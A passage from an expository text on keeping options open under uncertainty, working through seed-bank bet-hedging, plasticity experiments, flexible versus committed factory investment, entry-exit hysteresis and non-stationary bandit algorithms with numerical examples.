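Converting this back from logarithms gives the geometric mean of the yearly factors, which is the long-run growth rate. Setting the derivative with respect to g to zero gives the best share:

g = (pY − V)/(Y − V).

In a constructed example, a sprouted seed yields 10 seeds in a good year and none in a bad one, 90% of buried seeds survive each year, and good and bad years are equally likely. The best share of seeds to sprout each year for long-run growth is (5 − 0.9)/(10 − 0.9), or about 45%. The population then grows fivefold in a good year and shrinks to 0.49 of its size in a bad one, so its long-run growth is √(5 × 0.49), or about 1.57-fold a year.

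If every seed sprouted, the average yearly growth factor would be 5, but the first bad year would kill everything. After ten years, the expected number of seeds per original seed would be almost 10 million. That average comes entirely from a 1-in-1,024 chance of ten good years in a row, which would leave 10 billion. *On Population Growth in a Randomly Varying Environment* (Lewontin and Cohen, 1969) shows more generally that a population's expected size can grow without limit while its extinction becomes almost certain.

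| Share that sprouts | Average growth, even odds | Long-run growth, even odds | Long-run growth, 90% good years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.7 | 1.40 | 2.38 |
| 45% | 2.7 | 1.57 | 3.96 |
| 80% | 4.2 | 1.21 | 5.58 |
| 89% | 4.5 | 0.94 | 5.73 |
| 100% | 5.0 | 0 | 0 |

If 90% of years are good, the best share of seeds to germinate rises to 89%. If the odds then became even, the population of a plant adapted to that climate would shrink by about 6% a year and could eventually die out. The population of a plant adapted to even odds would still grow almost fourfold a year in the better climate, though more slowly than those of plants that held fewer seeds back.

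The reserve is worthwhile only if bad years are bad enough. If a sprouted seed left an average of 0.5 seeds in a bad year instead of none, all the seeds should sprout. In general, they should all sprout if V multiplied by the average of 1/yield is at most 1. In this example, that product is 0.9 × ½ × (1/10 + 1/0.5) = 0.945.

Conditions underground can also change so that fewer buried seeds survive. If only half survived each year, long-run growth would fall from 1.57 to 1.15, but the best share to sprout would rise only from 45% to 47%, because buried seeds would still be the only ones to survive a bad year. If fewer than about 38% survived, the population would shrink whatever share sprouted.

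The geometric mean is also less reliable for small populations. Five bad years in a row reduce 100 seeds to about 3 if 45% sprout each year, but to about 19 if 20% do, although the 20% strategy grows more slowly in the long run. *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* concludes that the variance of growth matters too. It cites a study by Weissman and colleagues, which found that the geometric mean alone doesn't predict when bet-hedging is an advantage.

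### The lineage's options

A single seed gains nothing by waiting. It leaves 5 seeds on average if it sprouts now, but 4.5 if it waits a year, because it may die in the ground. It also gets no new information while it waits, so waiting has no quasi-option value. The option belongs to the lineage (all the descendants of one plant), which can start again after a drought only if some of its seeds haven't sprouted.

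Neither kind of seed takes over when 45% sprout, because both do equally well on average when success is measured as a share of the next year's seeds. The population grows fivefold in a good year, so a sprouted seed's 10 offspring are twice the average contribution. In a bad year it contributes nothing. A buried seed contributes only 0.18 times the average in a good year, but 1.82 times the average in a bad one, when few other seeds survive. Each kind's relative contribution therefore averages exactly 1. A gambler with logarithmic utility, like the household in the saving example, would divide her money in the same proportions. The plants don't have to dislike risk, because the logarithm arises from growth multiplying from year to year.

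The reserve is useful only because a bad year hits all of the seeds at once. If rain fell in patches and half of the seeds landed in wet places every year, they could all sprout and the lineage would grow fivefold each year. Scattering seeds widely can therefore partly replace burying them. Different ways of spreading risk over time can also replace one another. *Optimal germination timing in unpredictable environments* models plants that face uncertainty about both when the growing season will start and whether the year will be good. In this model, the more seeds stay dormant from one year to the next, the more of the others should risk sprouting early.

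### Specialists, generalists and mixed lineages

Seeds are an unusually simple case because a buried seed does about equally well in any year. More often, an organism suited to one condition does badly in another. The ecologist Richard Levins represented this trade-off with a fitness set, in which each possible type of organism is a point on a graph. The horizontal axis shows the organism's fitness, or number of surviving offspring, in one condition, and the vertical axis shows its fitness in the other.

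Suppose a wet specialist leaves 4 offspring in wet conditions and 0.5 in dry ones, and a dry specialist does the reverse. The straight line between (4, 0.5) and (0.5, 4) passes through (2.25, 2.25). If the fitness set bulges outward, some generalist lies beyond the line, for example at (3, 3). If it curves inward, the best generalist lies below the line, for example at (2, 2). A lineage that produces both specialists at random in equal proportions averages 2.25 offspring per individual in either condition, which puts it at the midpoint of the line.

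The next table compares these types when wet and dry conditions are equally common.

| Type | Both conditions within each lifetime | One condition per generation |
|---|---|---|
| One specialist | 2.25 | 1.41 |
| Half of each specialist | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Generalist, inward curve | 2 | 2 |
| Generalist, outward bulge | 3 | 3 |

When both conditions occur within a lifetime, the effects of an individual's good and bad spells add up, and a specialist does better than the weaker generalist. When conditions change between generations, a lineage's growth multiplies from one generation to the next, and the same specialist does worse than the generalist. The mixed lineage does better than both, so flexibility doesn't require flexible individuals. The left-hand column assumes that a bad spell only reduces the number of offspring. If it could kill the organism, the effects of good and bad spells would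 multiply within a lifetime too.

Slow change favors specialists again. If the climate stays wet for a hundred generations, wet specialists multiply fourfold each generation and the mixed lineage only 2.25-fold. Natural selection can then replace one specialist with another each time the climate changes, which biologists call adaptive tracking. This replacement happens through births and deaths, whereas a factory owner can pay to retool. It also requires the other specialist to survive or arise again by mutation, and in this example a million dry specialists would shrink to one in 20 wet generations.

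Sometimes neither diversity nor tracking is needed. *A Model for the Generation and Transmission of Variations in Evolution* (2013) finds that a population can adapt to small fluctuations without any diversity. Random differences between genetically identical individuals are also a disadvantage if conditions are similar enough from one generation to the next.

### Cues and random switching

An organism that can detect what is coming can also use phenotypic plasticity, in which the same genes produce different bodies or behavior in different conditions. *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment when a correlation may …* (1967), a sequel to Cohen's model, shows that long-run growth rises with the correlation between environmental signals and later yields.

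In the seed example with even odds, suppose that early rainfall correctly predicts nine out of ten years. After a good sign, 89% of the seeds should sprout, and after a bad one, about 1%. Long-run growth rises from 1.57 to 2.27. Because the sign is imperfect, 11% of the seeds should stay buried even when it is good, so it reduces the need for bet-hedging but doesn't remove it.

Plasticity may be a way to hedge. *The genetics of phenotypic plasticity. X. Variation versus uncertainty* reports that extreme plasticity can evolve even when conditions change after an organism develops, making its response less reliable. If the organism's offspring spread widely, they develop in different ways, and some are likely to do well.

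Many bacteria switch between types at random. Suppose that two conditions alternate, each lasting τ hours on average, and that each favors a different type of cell. If cells switch at a rate H per hour, the population's logarithm loses about Hτ during each period, because cells that switch too early grow slowly. But when conditions change, cells of the newly favored type must multiply from a small number. The rarer they are, the longer this takes, which adds a loss of about ln(1/H) plus a constant. The total is smallest when

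H = 1/τ.

If each condition lasts 100 hours, about 1% of the cells should switch each hour. This result holds only if conditions last long enough for the better type to take over.

A sensor avoids both losses but slows growth all the time, say by c per hour. If the favored type's growth rate exceeds the other's by Δ, and a cell with a sensor responds at once, sensing is worthwhile as long as

c < [1 + ln(Δτ/2)]/τ.

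With Δ = 1 per hour, a sensor is worth up to 0.049 per hour if conditions last 100 hours, but only 0.007 if they last 1,000, because it is useful only when conditions change. A sensor is worth more when the next condition is harder to predict. If there are five conditions instead of two, and the other four are equally likely to come next, the limit for conditions that last 100 hours rises to 0.063 per hour.

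### The speed and predictability of change

Botero, Weissing and colleagues (2015) simulated competition among all of these responses in *Evolutionary tipping points in the capacity to adapt to environmental change*. They modeled animals whose insulation had to match a temperature that rose and fell in regular cycles. They varied the number of generations per cycle and the correlation between temperature and a cue the animals received beforehand. For each combination, they ran 100 populations of 5,000 animals for 50,000 generations.

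When change was fast and predictable, the animals evolved to adjust their insulation throughout life. When cycles were slower, each animal adjusted only once, during development, because the benefit of further adjustments no longer outweighed their drawbacks. Hibernation is an example of repeated adjustment. The water flea *Daphnia cucullata* adjusts once, developing a protective helmet for life if there are predatory fish where it lives.

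Without reliable cues, the speed of change determined which response evolved. If the whole temperature cycle fitted into one lifetime, the animals evolved a fixed, intermediate level of insulation. This generalist's insulation rarely suited the temperature exactly but was never far off. If a cycle took about three generations, the same genes produced heavily or lightly insulated animals at random. If change was slow enough, insulation evolved to track the temperature.

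*Evolution of anticipatory effects mediated by epigenetic changes* describes a similar simulation, in which some form of plasticity consistently evolved if a cycle took fewer than 100 generations and predictability was at least 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Such thresholds depend on how much plasticity reduces fitness. When Botero and colleagues doubled this reduction, cues had to be more reliable before plasticity was worthwhile.

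Botero and colleagues then changed the speed or predictability of the temperature cycle after the populations had adapted. Populations could survive fairly large changes if the same kind of response still worked, but even a small change often led to extinction if a different kind was needed. In one case, the researchers lowered predictability from 0.3 to 0.2 when each cycle lasted one generation. The population began to shrink immediately, and in most runs it died out before the necessary mutations appeared. Raising predictability, which made cues more reliable, was also dangerous.

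Plasticity has an important limit as a way of keeping options open. An animal that adjusts to its surroundings can cope with many temperatures, but its genes may commit it to relying on cues. Once those cues become unreliable, its lineage has to evolve a different way of developing, and a shrinking population produces few useful mutations. The simulation covers only one trait with assumed penalties, so its boundaries don't predict when any real species will collapse.

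The danger is greater for species that have few offspring. *Adaptive and nonadaptive plasticity in changing environments* finds that plasticity is particularly important for such species, which include many birds and mammals. Species with many offspring may survive through genetic change or random variation, unless conditions change quickly.

### Evidence from deserts and ponds

Cohen's model predicts that plants with more variable yields should hold back more seeds from sprouting. Venable's *Bet Hedging in a Guild of Desert Annuals* (2007) tested this with 21 years of data from Tumamoc, in Arizona's Sonoran Desert. According to the Desert Laboratory's *Bet Hedging with Seed Banks*, species whose reproduction was more sensitive to rainfall had a smaller share of their seeds sprout, as predicted.

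*Dormancy and Germination in a Guild of Sonoran Desert Annuals* tested whether buried seeds stay dormant only until the right weather arrives. It exposed seeds of eight species to many combinations of summer heat and rain, followed by temperatures and day lengths from different parts of the germination season. Usually fewer than half of the seeds sprouted, and many living seeds didn't respond to any combination. The species also responded differently to the treatments, so the plants seem to use both environmental cues and bet-hedging.

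Together these findings are good evidence for bet-hedging, though the species comparison can't rule out that rain-sensitive plants differ in some other way that keeps their seeds dormant. Seed survival also varies, and the value of waiting depends on it.

The pattern doesn't extend to every organism in an unpredictable habitat. *Variation in developmental rates is not linked to environmental unpredictability* found no link between unpredictability and variation in how fast the eggs of annual killifishes develop. These fish live in temporary pools, where such variation might be expected as a hedge.

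### Evolution in the laboratory

In one laboratory experiment, biologists exposed the green alga *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii* to alternating herbicides. Switching between atrazine and carbetamide every week produced a generalist population with higher resistance, though this resistance had a drawback. Fluctuation alone doesn't determine whether a generalist evolves, because with other herbicide combinations alternation sometimes prevented resistance, sometimes made it evolve faster and sometimes had no effect.

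Worms provide clearer evidence for plasticity than for random diversification. In *Adaptation to Temporally Fluctuating Environments by the Evolution of Maternal Effects*, populations of *Caenorhabditis elegans* hatched with or without oxygen. Embryos survive a lack of oxygen better if their mothers provide more glycogen, a form of stored sugar. When the two conditions strictly alternated, mothers that had experienced normal oxygen evolved to provide more glycogen, and mothers that had experienced no oxygen evolved to provide less. When the conditions changed irregularly, mothers didn't vary their provisions at random, although theory predicted they would.

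Random switching evolved in an experiment by Beaumont and colleagues (2009). *The evolutionary emergence of stochastic phenotype switching in bacteria* (Rainey, Beaumont and colleagues, 2011) describes the method. The experimenters alternated twelve populations of *Pseudomonas fluorescens* between still and shaken broth. After three days in each, they spread the cells on plates and looked at the colonies that formed. They excluded the type that had founded the population, then started the next round from a single colony of a new type.

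At first, each new type arose by mutation. In the ninth round, two of the twelve populations evolved bacteria that switched rapidly between two forms, one in which most cells had a thick capsule and one in which most did not. One of these lines had nine mutations. The last was enough to cause switching even in the original bacterium, but it could spread only because earlier mutations had made the switching bacteria's immediate ancestor less fit.

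Rainey and colleagues think two features of the experiment were responsible. Excluding the old type rewarded novelty, and starting again from a single colony removed the disadvantage of producing some poorly adapted cells. They call the evidence suggestive rather than proof. They also mention an experiment in which *Salmonella* went through seven rounds of alternating selection without evolving new switching types. Simple fluctuation may therefore not be enough, although more rounds might have produced such types.

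In the *Pseudomonas* experiment, the conditions depended on what the bacteria had become, so it resembles a contest with an opponent more than a run of good and bad years. Rainey and colleagues compare the setup to an immune system that detects common bacteria and misses rare ones. In a later mathematical model by Libby and Rainey, bacteria that switched forms could displace others even if their new forms were poorly suited to the surroundings, because being different was enough to escape.

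## Choosing a factory: when commitment and specialization win

A factory owner faces much the same choice as the desert plant's lineage, because equipment that suits one condition very well often does badly in another. But she can pay to refit her machines when conditions change, and her competitors respond to what she builds.

George Stigler described the basic trade-off in 1939, and Boyer and Moreaux (1995), in *Capacity Commitment Versus Flexibility*, summarize it as a choice between two kinds of equipment. One reaches a very low average cost at a single level of output but becomes expensive at any other level. The other never gets as cheap, but its average cost stays fairly flat over a wide range of output.

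Suppose a specialized plant makes 100 units for 8 each, and its cost per unit rises by 0.01 times the square of the difference between output and 100. A more tolerant plant makes 100 units for 9 each, and its cost per unit rises by only 0.001 times that square. If customers always order 100 units, the specialized plant saves 1 per unit. If they order 80 or 120, a unit costs 12 at the specialized plant and 9.4 at the tolerant one. Unit costs are equal when orders differ from 100 by about 10.5 units.

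EconoSpeak's *The Mirage of Economic Efficiency* (2008) illustrates the same point with power stations. A nuclear plant may be the cheapest way to meet steady demand, but a utility may need its peak capacity only a tenth of the time. A less efficient coal plant that starts quickly can be the better choice for those peaks.

### Retooling a specialized plant

Stigler's trade-off concerns how much demand varies. How long each kind of demand lasts matters too, especially if the owner can convert her plant.

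In a constructed example, customers want either cans or bottles, and each period they switch from one to the other with probability p. A specialized plant earns 1 in a period if it makes what they want and nothing otherwise. Retooling it costs 3 and takes effect at once. A general plant makes both and earns 0.7 every period. The discount factor is 0.9, and a specialized plant starts out making the right product.

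If the owner retools after every switch, the plant's total value V satisfies

V = 1 + 0.9[(1 − p)V + p(V − 3)].

Multiplying V by 0.1 gives the steady income per period that would be worth the same:

1 − 2.7p.

If she never retools, the plant makes the right product t periods later with probability ½[1 + (1 − 2p)^t]. Adding up the discounted earnings and again multiplying by 0.1 gives

½ × [1 + 0.1/(1 − 0.9(1 − 2p))].

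The option to retool is worth the difference between these two averages, or nothing if never retooling is better.

| Chance of a switch, p | Always retools | Never retools | Value of the option to retool | Best plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | Specialized |
| 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.05 | Specialized |
| 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.10 | Specialized |
| 0.10 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.05 | Specialized |
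| 0.12 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.02 | General |
| 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0 | General |

The value of the option to retool rises and then falls as demand switches more often, peaking when p is about 0.046 and each kind of demand lasts about 22 periods on average. The owner has no reason to retool if demand never switches, and won't recover the cost if the new demand ends too soon. Without further retooling, having the right plant instead of the wrong one is worth 1/(0.1 + 1.8p) in total. This is 5.3 when p is 0.05, but it falls below the retooling cost of 3 once p exceeds about 0.13. The general plant is already the best choice once p exceeds 0.11.

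The option to retool also makes specialization more attractive. With it, the owner should choose the general plant only once p exceeds 0.11, rather than 0.083. If retooling took a whole period in which the plant earned nothing, each switch would cost her 4 instead of 3, and the threshold would fall back to 0.083.

Cheaper retooling has the opposite effect. Boyer and Moreaux cite estimates that computer-controlled "flexible manufacturing systems" cut the time needed to reset equipment by a factor of about 10. In 1988, General Motors engineers could set up a plant over a weekend to make trial versions of the next year's models and have it ready to make the current ones again on Monday morning, a job that had once taken weeks. If the cost of retooling in the example fell from 3 to 0.3, a specialized plant would earn at least 0.73 however often demand switched, and nobody would need the general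 one. But the new systems cost more to install.

### Committing to an output before a rival

Rivals can shorten a firm's wait to invest, as they do for the copper deposit, and can also give it a reason to limit its own later choices. Munoz-Garcia (2017) notes in *Strategic Pre-Commitment* that limiting its choices can benefit the firm, even though it seems like a bad idea, if other players know which actions the firm has given up and behave differently as a result.

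Suppose a product's price is a − Q, where Q is total output, and production costs nothing. Suppose also that a is 100 + d or 100 − d with equal odds, where d is at most 40. A firm without rivals earns 2,500 on average if it fixes its output at 50 in advance. If it waits to see a and then produces a/2, it earns 2,500 + d²/4 on average, so it should wait whenever demand is uncertain.

With a rival, the answer can change. If the first firm commits to an output q before it knows a, the rival sees both q and a and produces (a − q)/2. The price is then also (a − q)/2, so the first firm earns on average

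q × (100 − q)/2.

Its best choice is q = 50, which earns 1,250. If it waits instead, both firms produce a/3 and each earns a²/9, which averages

(10,000 + d²)/9.

Commitment is better if d is below about 35 (d² < 1,250). The firm gains from committing because the rival then produces only 25 units on average instead of 33.3. But the firm can no longer expand when demand is high or cut back when demand is low, and that flexibility is worth more when d is larger.

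The first firm gains from committing only if it can't reverse the commitment. If a is 100 and the rival produces 25, the first firm would earn more by cutting its own output to 37.5. If it could do so freely, the rival would expect the cut and produce more, and both would end up producing 33.3. Irreversibility therefore helps the firm here, whereas it was a drawback of acting early in the valley and at the mine.

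The rival also has to see the commitment. If the rival has to guess, the first firm can do no better than commit to 33.3 units and earn 1,111, which is never more than it would earn by waiting. But *Observability, Commitment and Flexibility* finds that a firm is sometimes better off observing its competitor's technology than having its own observed, and sometimes the reverse.

Ruble (2016), in *The scaling up of capacity in duopoly under uncertainty*, describes an early version of this comparison by Spencer and Brander (1992). They too assumed linear demand and found that a firm should commit first as long as uncertainty isn't too large. In their model, the firm must invest either entirely before or entirely after it learns about demand, whereas Ruble allows one firm to do some of each. Building on a result by Maggi, he shows that when the future cost of capital is uncertain, some early commitment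 is always worthwhile unless that cost might rise high enough to shut down the whole industry.

Partial commitment helps in the example too. When d is 40, committing to 50 units earns 1,250 and waiting earns 1,289. If the firm instead commits to 30 units and can add more later, it earns 1,314. In a weak market, where a is 60, its 30 units limit the rival to 15, and it earns 450 instead of the 400 it would earn by waiting. In a strong market it expands to 46.7 units, the same amount it would have produced without the commitment.

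### When both firms can commit, or one can stay out

The rival may also be able to commit. If d is 20 and both firms commit at the same time, each produces 33.3 units and earns 1,111. If both waited, each would earn 1,156. But a firm that waited alone would earn only 725, and a firm that committed alone would earn 1,250, so both commit and earn less than if both had waited.

Dewit and Leahy (1999), in *Fighting over Uncertain Demand*, find the same problem in a model where firms invest in equipment that lowers their production costs. Both firms invest early when uncertainty is low, although both would earn more by waiting, and both wait when uncertainty is high. In between, each firm does best to copy the other, so they may both invest early or both wait. If one firm has lower costs, it will invest early at higher levels of uncertainty than its rival will. If the cost difference is large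 enough, only the lower-cost firm invests early at intermediate levels.

Customers may benefit from commitments that hurt the firms. In the example, total output averages 66.7 units when both firms wait and 75 when one commits, so commitment lowers the average price from 33.3 to 25. Dewit and Leahy find that, when the firms have equal costs, early investment by both is best for society only if uncertainty is very low. At higher levels, the loss of flexibility outweighs the benefit to customers.

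Commitment can also keep a competitor out, as in Munoz-Garcia's example of an established firm that invests so heavily in capacity that entering the market would be unprofitable. Suppose the rival must pay 800 to enter before it learns the level of demand, and d is 20. If the first firm waits, the rival expects to earn 1,156 and enters. If the first firm visibly commits to 50 units, the rival expects to earn only 725 and stays out, and the first firm earns 2,500. Once d exceeds about 26.5, the rival enters despite the commitment. It can adjust to demand when the first firm can't, so its average earnings, 625 + d²/4, rise with volatility until they exceed the cost of entry.

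### Flexible and inflexible plants in one market

Boyer and Moreaux apply this reasoning to the choice of equipment. Two firms each choose between a flexible plant, which costs more to build but can produce any amount, and an inflexible one, which runs at full capacity or not at all. The firms then learn the level of demand and produce.

If its rival's plant is inflexible, a firm with a flexible plant gains V/(4b) from fluctuations in demand, where V is the variance of demand and b is how far the price falls for each extra unit sold. If the rival's plant is flexible too, the gain is only V/(9b), because both firms expand when demand is high, which lowers the price.

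This is one reason identical firms may choose different plants. In a numerical case from Boyer and Moreaux where one firm chooses first, neither firm is flexible when demand volatility is low. As volatility rises, only the second firm is flexible, then only the first, and finally both. More volatility can therefore lead a firm to give up flexibility because its rival has adopted it.

Firms can also get stuck with flexible plants when both would be much better off with inflexible ones. Suppose that demand is 90 or 110, that an inflexible plant always makes 25 units, and that a flexible one costs 183 more. With two inflexible plants, each firm earns 1,250, and a firm that switched alone would earn 1,248. With two flexible plants, each firm earns 939, and a firm that switched back alone would earn 937.5. In either case, neither firm has a reason to change alone. Both earn more with inflexible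 plants because neither can give in to the temptation to produce more. The margins are narrow, so a small change in the cost of flexibility would remove one outcome or the other.

In the published version of *Capacity Commitment versus Flexibility*, Boyer and Moreaux (1997) find that this trap can occur when volatility is low and the market is medium-sized. Inflexible plants do well under similar conditions, while high volatility or a very large market favors flexible ones.

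For a firm that sells two products, flexibility is the ability to move capacity from one to the other. This is most useful if demand for one product tends to be high when demand for the other is low. *Strategic Technology Choice and Capacity Investment under Demand Uncertainty* finds that a flexible firm benefits from a low correlation between the two demands, but the size of the benefit depends on its competitor's technology. When customers can more easily substitute one product for the other, a firm without competitors has more reason to choose flexibility, while a firm with a competitor may have more reason or less.

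### Why firms stay in losing markets

An owner who has paid to enter a market may stay even if she wouldn't enter it now. Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, studies a firm that can enter and leave as the price of its product moves at random. It enters at a price above its running costs plus interest on the cost of entry. It leaves at a price below its running costs minus interest on the cost of exit. Between the two prices it carries on as before, so whether it is operating depends on its past. Economists call this hysteresis.

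For example, suppose a factory costs 1 a year to run, and entering the market also costs 1. Leaving is free, the interest rate is 4%, and the price P has no trend and a volatility of 20%. An idle factory is then worth AP², and a running one is worth

25P − 25 + B/P,

where A and B are constants that measure the value of being able to start and to stop. At the entry price, the running factory must be worth 1 more than the idle one. At the exit price, the two must be worth the same. Their slopes must also be equal at both prices, as in the smooth-pasting condition for the mine. These four equations determine A, B and the two prices.

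| Volatility | Cost of entry | Enters at | Leaves at |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| 11.5% | 1 | 1.28 | 0.82 |
| 20% | 1 | 1.42 | 0.75 |
| 20% | 0.1 | 1.16 | 0.87 |

A cost of only 0.1, or about five weeks of running costs, still produces a wide gap between the entry and exit prices. Dixit likewise finds that hysteresis is significant even when sunk costs are small. The owner keeps operating at a loss because the price may recover, and if she closed the factory she would have to pay to enter again. Greater volatility raises the entry price, as it does for the mine, but it also lowers the exit price, so firms may enter and exit less often in a more volatile market.

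This fits how firms seem to behave. *Investment and Hysteresis* (Dixit, 1992) describes firms that invest only when the price is well above long-run average cost, and that stay in business for long periods while losing money. Managers might also keep a losing business open because they are reluctant to admit a mistake, so the behavior alone doesn't prove that they value the option to continue.

Hysteresis can also delay a recovery. According to EconoSpeak, the United States pressed Haiti to open its markets, and subsidized American rice then destroyed much of Haiti's capacity to grow rice. When food prices later soared, Haiti couldn't restore that capacity quickly.

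A cost of switching doesn't always keep a firm where it is, and research projects can show the opposite pattern. Weeds (1999), in *'Reverse Hysteresis'*, models a firm that doesn't know when its research will succeed or what the result will be worth. The firm waits longer to invest than a simple profit calculation would suggest, as in Dixit's model, but it may abandon the project sooner, sometimes while it still expects a profit.

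### Evidence on specialized and flexible firms

In 1989, manufacturers in 26 countries were running about 800 flexible manufacturing systems. Boyer and Moreaux report that Japan had 24% of them and the United States 16%, although Japan's economy was 40% the size of the American one. They suggest that American firms tended to move first in industries where an inflexible plant is best for the leader, and Japanese firms in industries where a flexible one is. Other economists point to cheaper capital in Japan, managers with longer horizons, and closer coordination with suppliers. A comparison of two countries can't separate these explanations.

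According to Boyer and Moreaux, Röller and Tombak (1993) compared industries as well as countries in Japanese and American data, and found that flexible systems were more common in larger and more concentrated markets, and where firms' products differed more. This agrees with Röller and Tombak's earlier theory that flexibility is more valuable in large markets with distinct products. But that theory also implies that firms selling identical products should never adopt flexible systems, and Boyer and Moreaux object that makers of fairly similar electronics and machine tools did adopt them. They attribute this to uncertain demand, which the earlier theory left out.

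These findings support the idea that flexibility depends on the market and on competitors. They are weaker evidence about the speed of change, because demand does not necessarily switch often in a large market with many different products. They also concern equipment, and a company with specialized machines may still sell to many kinds of customers.

A firm's specialization can also put other firms at risk. EconoSpeak describes a fire in July 1993 at a Sumitomo factory that made most of the world's supply of an epoxy resin for packaging computer chips. About 60% of all memory modules depended on that factory. Dealers paid about $33 for a megabyte of memory before the fire and $95 by the end of the month.

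## Slot machines and decision processes whose payoffs drift

The factory owner could see when customers switched from cans to bottles, but a gambler at a row of slot machines learns what a machine pays only by playing it. A firm that sets a price without knowing what customers will pay has the same problem. *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2014) traces these problems, called bandit problems, to a 1933 paper on drug testing.

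If the gambler always plays the machine that looks best, she may never discover a better one. Like the oil company that has to drill, she learns nothing by waiting. Playing a less promising machine usually earns her less now, but she can use what she learns on every later play. Researchers call this exploration, and they call playing the machine that looks best exploitation.

### What a trial is worth

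In a constructed example, a safe machine always pays 0.5. An uncertain machine's current payoff is 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.7. After each step, this payoff has probability p of being redrawn with the same odds, and otherwise stays the same. The discount factor is 0.95.

The first play of the uncertain machine earns 0.3 on average, so it costs the gambler 0.2. But if it pays 1, the next play will pay 1 with probability 1 − 0.7p. Suppose she stays until it pays 0 and then returns to the safe machine for good. After a 1, her expected gain over the safe machine is

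G = (1 − 0.7p)(0.5 + 0.95G) − 0.7p × 0.5,

which gives

G = (0.5 − 0.7p)/(0.05 + 0.665p).

The first trial therefore gains her

0.3 × (0.5 + 0.95G) − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.285G − 0.2.

This is positive only while p is below about 0.40. Change works much like a lower discount factor, because a winning streak may end at any step.

She can also go back to a machine that paid 0, since its payoff may have been redrawn by then. After k steps, it pays 1 with probability 0.3 × [1 − (1 − p)^k]. The table shows her best plan when she can return as often as she likes. Playing only the safe machine is worth 10.

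| Chance of a redraw, p | Gain over the safe machine | Safe plays after a 0 before she tries again | Chance of a 1 at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.65 | Never tries again | – |
| 0.01 | 2.33 | 34 | 9% |
| 0.05 | 1.73 | 14 | 16% |
| 0.10 | 1.29 | 10 | 21% |
| 0.20 | 0.71 | 7 | 25% |
| 0.30 | 0.29 | 7 | 28% |
| 0.40 | 0 | Never tries it at all | – |

As p rises to 0.20, she returns to the rejected machine sooner because its odds recover faster. But she also insists on better odds before she returns, because a win won't last as long.

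### Breaks, budgets and restless machines

This gambler knows p, but when nobody knows how payoffs change, researchers usually assume some limit on the change. In *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2008), Garivier and Moulines assume that average payoffs stay constant except for Υ abrupt breaks at unknown times.

Besbes and colleagues limit the total change in the machines' average payoffs. At each step they take the largest change in any machine's average, and the sum of these changes can't exceed a variation budget V. If two machines with averages of 0.4 and 0.6 swap averages, that uses 0.2 of the budget. A budget of 3 allows 15 such swaps, or a slow drift that adds up to the same total.

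Other models specify how each machine changes. In one that Gittins and Jones published in 1974, only the machine the gambler plays can change. Whittle (1988) introduced "restless bandits", in which every machine may change at every step, whether or not anyone plays it, according to a known random process. The uncertain machine in the example is restless. With many restless machines, the best plan is hard to compute.

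Regret measures how much less the gambler earns than a benchmark player. Besbes and colleagues use a benchmark player who always chooses the machine with the highest expected payoff at that moment, and researchers call regret against this player dynamic regret. An older benchmark is a player who picks the best single machine in hindsight and plays it throughout. Suppose machine A pays 1 and machine B pays 0 for the first half of the game, and then the payoffs swap. A gambler who always plays A earns as much as the older benchmark player, but only half of what she could have earned by switching.

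### Forgetting old payoffs

A common way to balance exploration and exploitation is to add a bonus to each machine's average payoff and play the machine with the highest total. These upper-confidence-bound methods, or UCB, give larger bonuses to machines the gambler knows less about. For payoffs between 0 and 1, a typical bonus is

√(½ log t / N),

where t is the number of plays so far and N is the number on that machine. If machine A has averaged 0.6 over 100 plays and machine B 0.5 over 4 plays, their bonuses are 0.15 and 0.76, so the gambler tries B next.

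Judging a machine by its average payoff over all plays works badly if a machine that used to pay well gets worse. Suppose a machine averages 0.9 over 1,000 plays and then drops to an average of 0.3. After another 100 plays, its overall average is still about 0.85.

Garivier and Moulines analyze two remedies. In their sliding-window method, the gambler first plays each machine once. From then on, she considers only her last τ plays. She averages each machine's payoffs within that window, adds a bonus based on how many of those plays were on that machine, and plays the machine with the highest total. With a window of 200, the declining machine's average would have fallen to 0.6 instead of 0.85. Plays of neglected machines also drop out of the window, so those machines' bonuses grow until she tries them again.

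The other remedy, which Kocsis and Szepesvári proposed, gives every past payoff a weight that shrinks with age. If the weight falls by 1% per step, a payoff from 100 steps ago has a weight of about 0.37, and the declining machine's average falls to about 0.52. The gambler uses the same weights to count her plays. The factor of 0.99 applies to past payoffs and is separate from the usual discount factor γ, which applies to future ones.

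Both methods have to strike a balance. With a short memory, the gambler's estimates depend too much on luck, and with a long one they include payoffs that are no longer relevant. For a game of T plays with payoffs between 0 and 1, Garivier and Moulines suggest a window of

2√(T log T / Υ).

For 10,000 plays and 2 breaks, that is about 429 plays. With 32 breaks, it is about 107.

Garivier and Moulines prove that, with such a window, regret grows no faster than √(ΥT log T). No method can guarantee a rate below √T when payoffs may break. If nothing changes, the regret of ordinary UCB grows only like log T. But UCB achieves this by rarely playing machines that look inferior, so it may miss an improvement in one of them for a very long time. They also show that any method with such low regret in a fixed environment can lose on the order of T/log T after a break.

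In one simulation, one machine has a success rate of 0.5 throughout, while another starts at 0.4, rises to 0.9 after 3,000 plays and falls back after 5,000. Ordinary UCB detects the rise quickly because it has played that machine rarely and still gives it a large bonus. After the fall, UCB takes a very long time to return to the steady machine. Both forgetting methods adapt much faster overall.

Researchers also use this approach inside larger learning systems. *Agent57* (2020) describes a program that plays Atari video games and uses a simplified sliding-window UCB.

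### How much regret is unavoidable?

With K machines, a variation budget of V and T plays, Besbes and colleagues show that the lowest regret anyone can guarantee is of the order

(KV)^(1/3) × T^(2/3),

apart from a factor that depends only on the logarithm of K. To see where this rate comes from, imagine two machines and an opponent who divides the game into batches of Δ plays. In each batch, the opponent picks a machine at random and raises its average payoff from ½ to ½ + ε. If ε is about 1/√Δ, the gambler can't reliably identify the better machine before the batch ends. She therefore loses about √Δ per batch, or T/√Δ in total.

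The opponent uses about ε of the budget per batch, or T/Δ^(3/2) in total. Setting this total equal to V gives batches of length (T/V)^(2/3) and a total loss of about V^(1/3) × T^(2/3).

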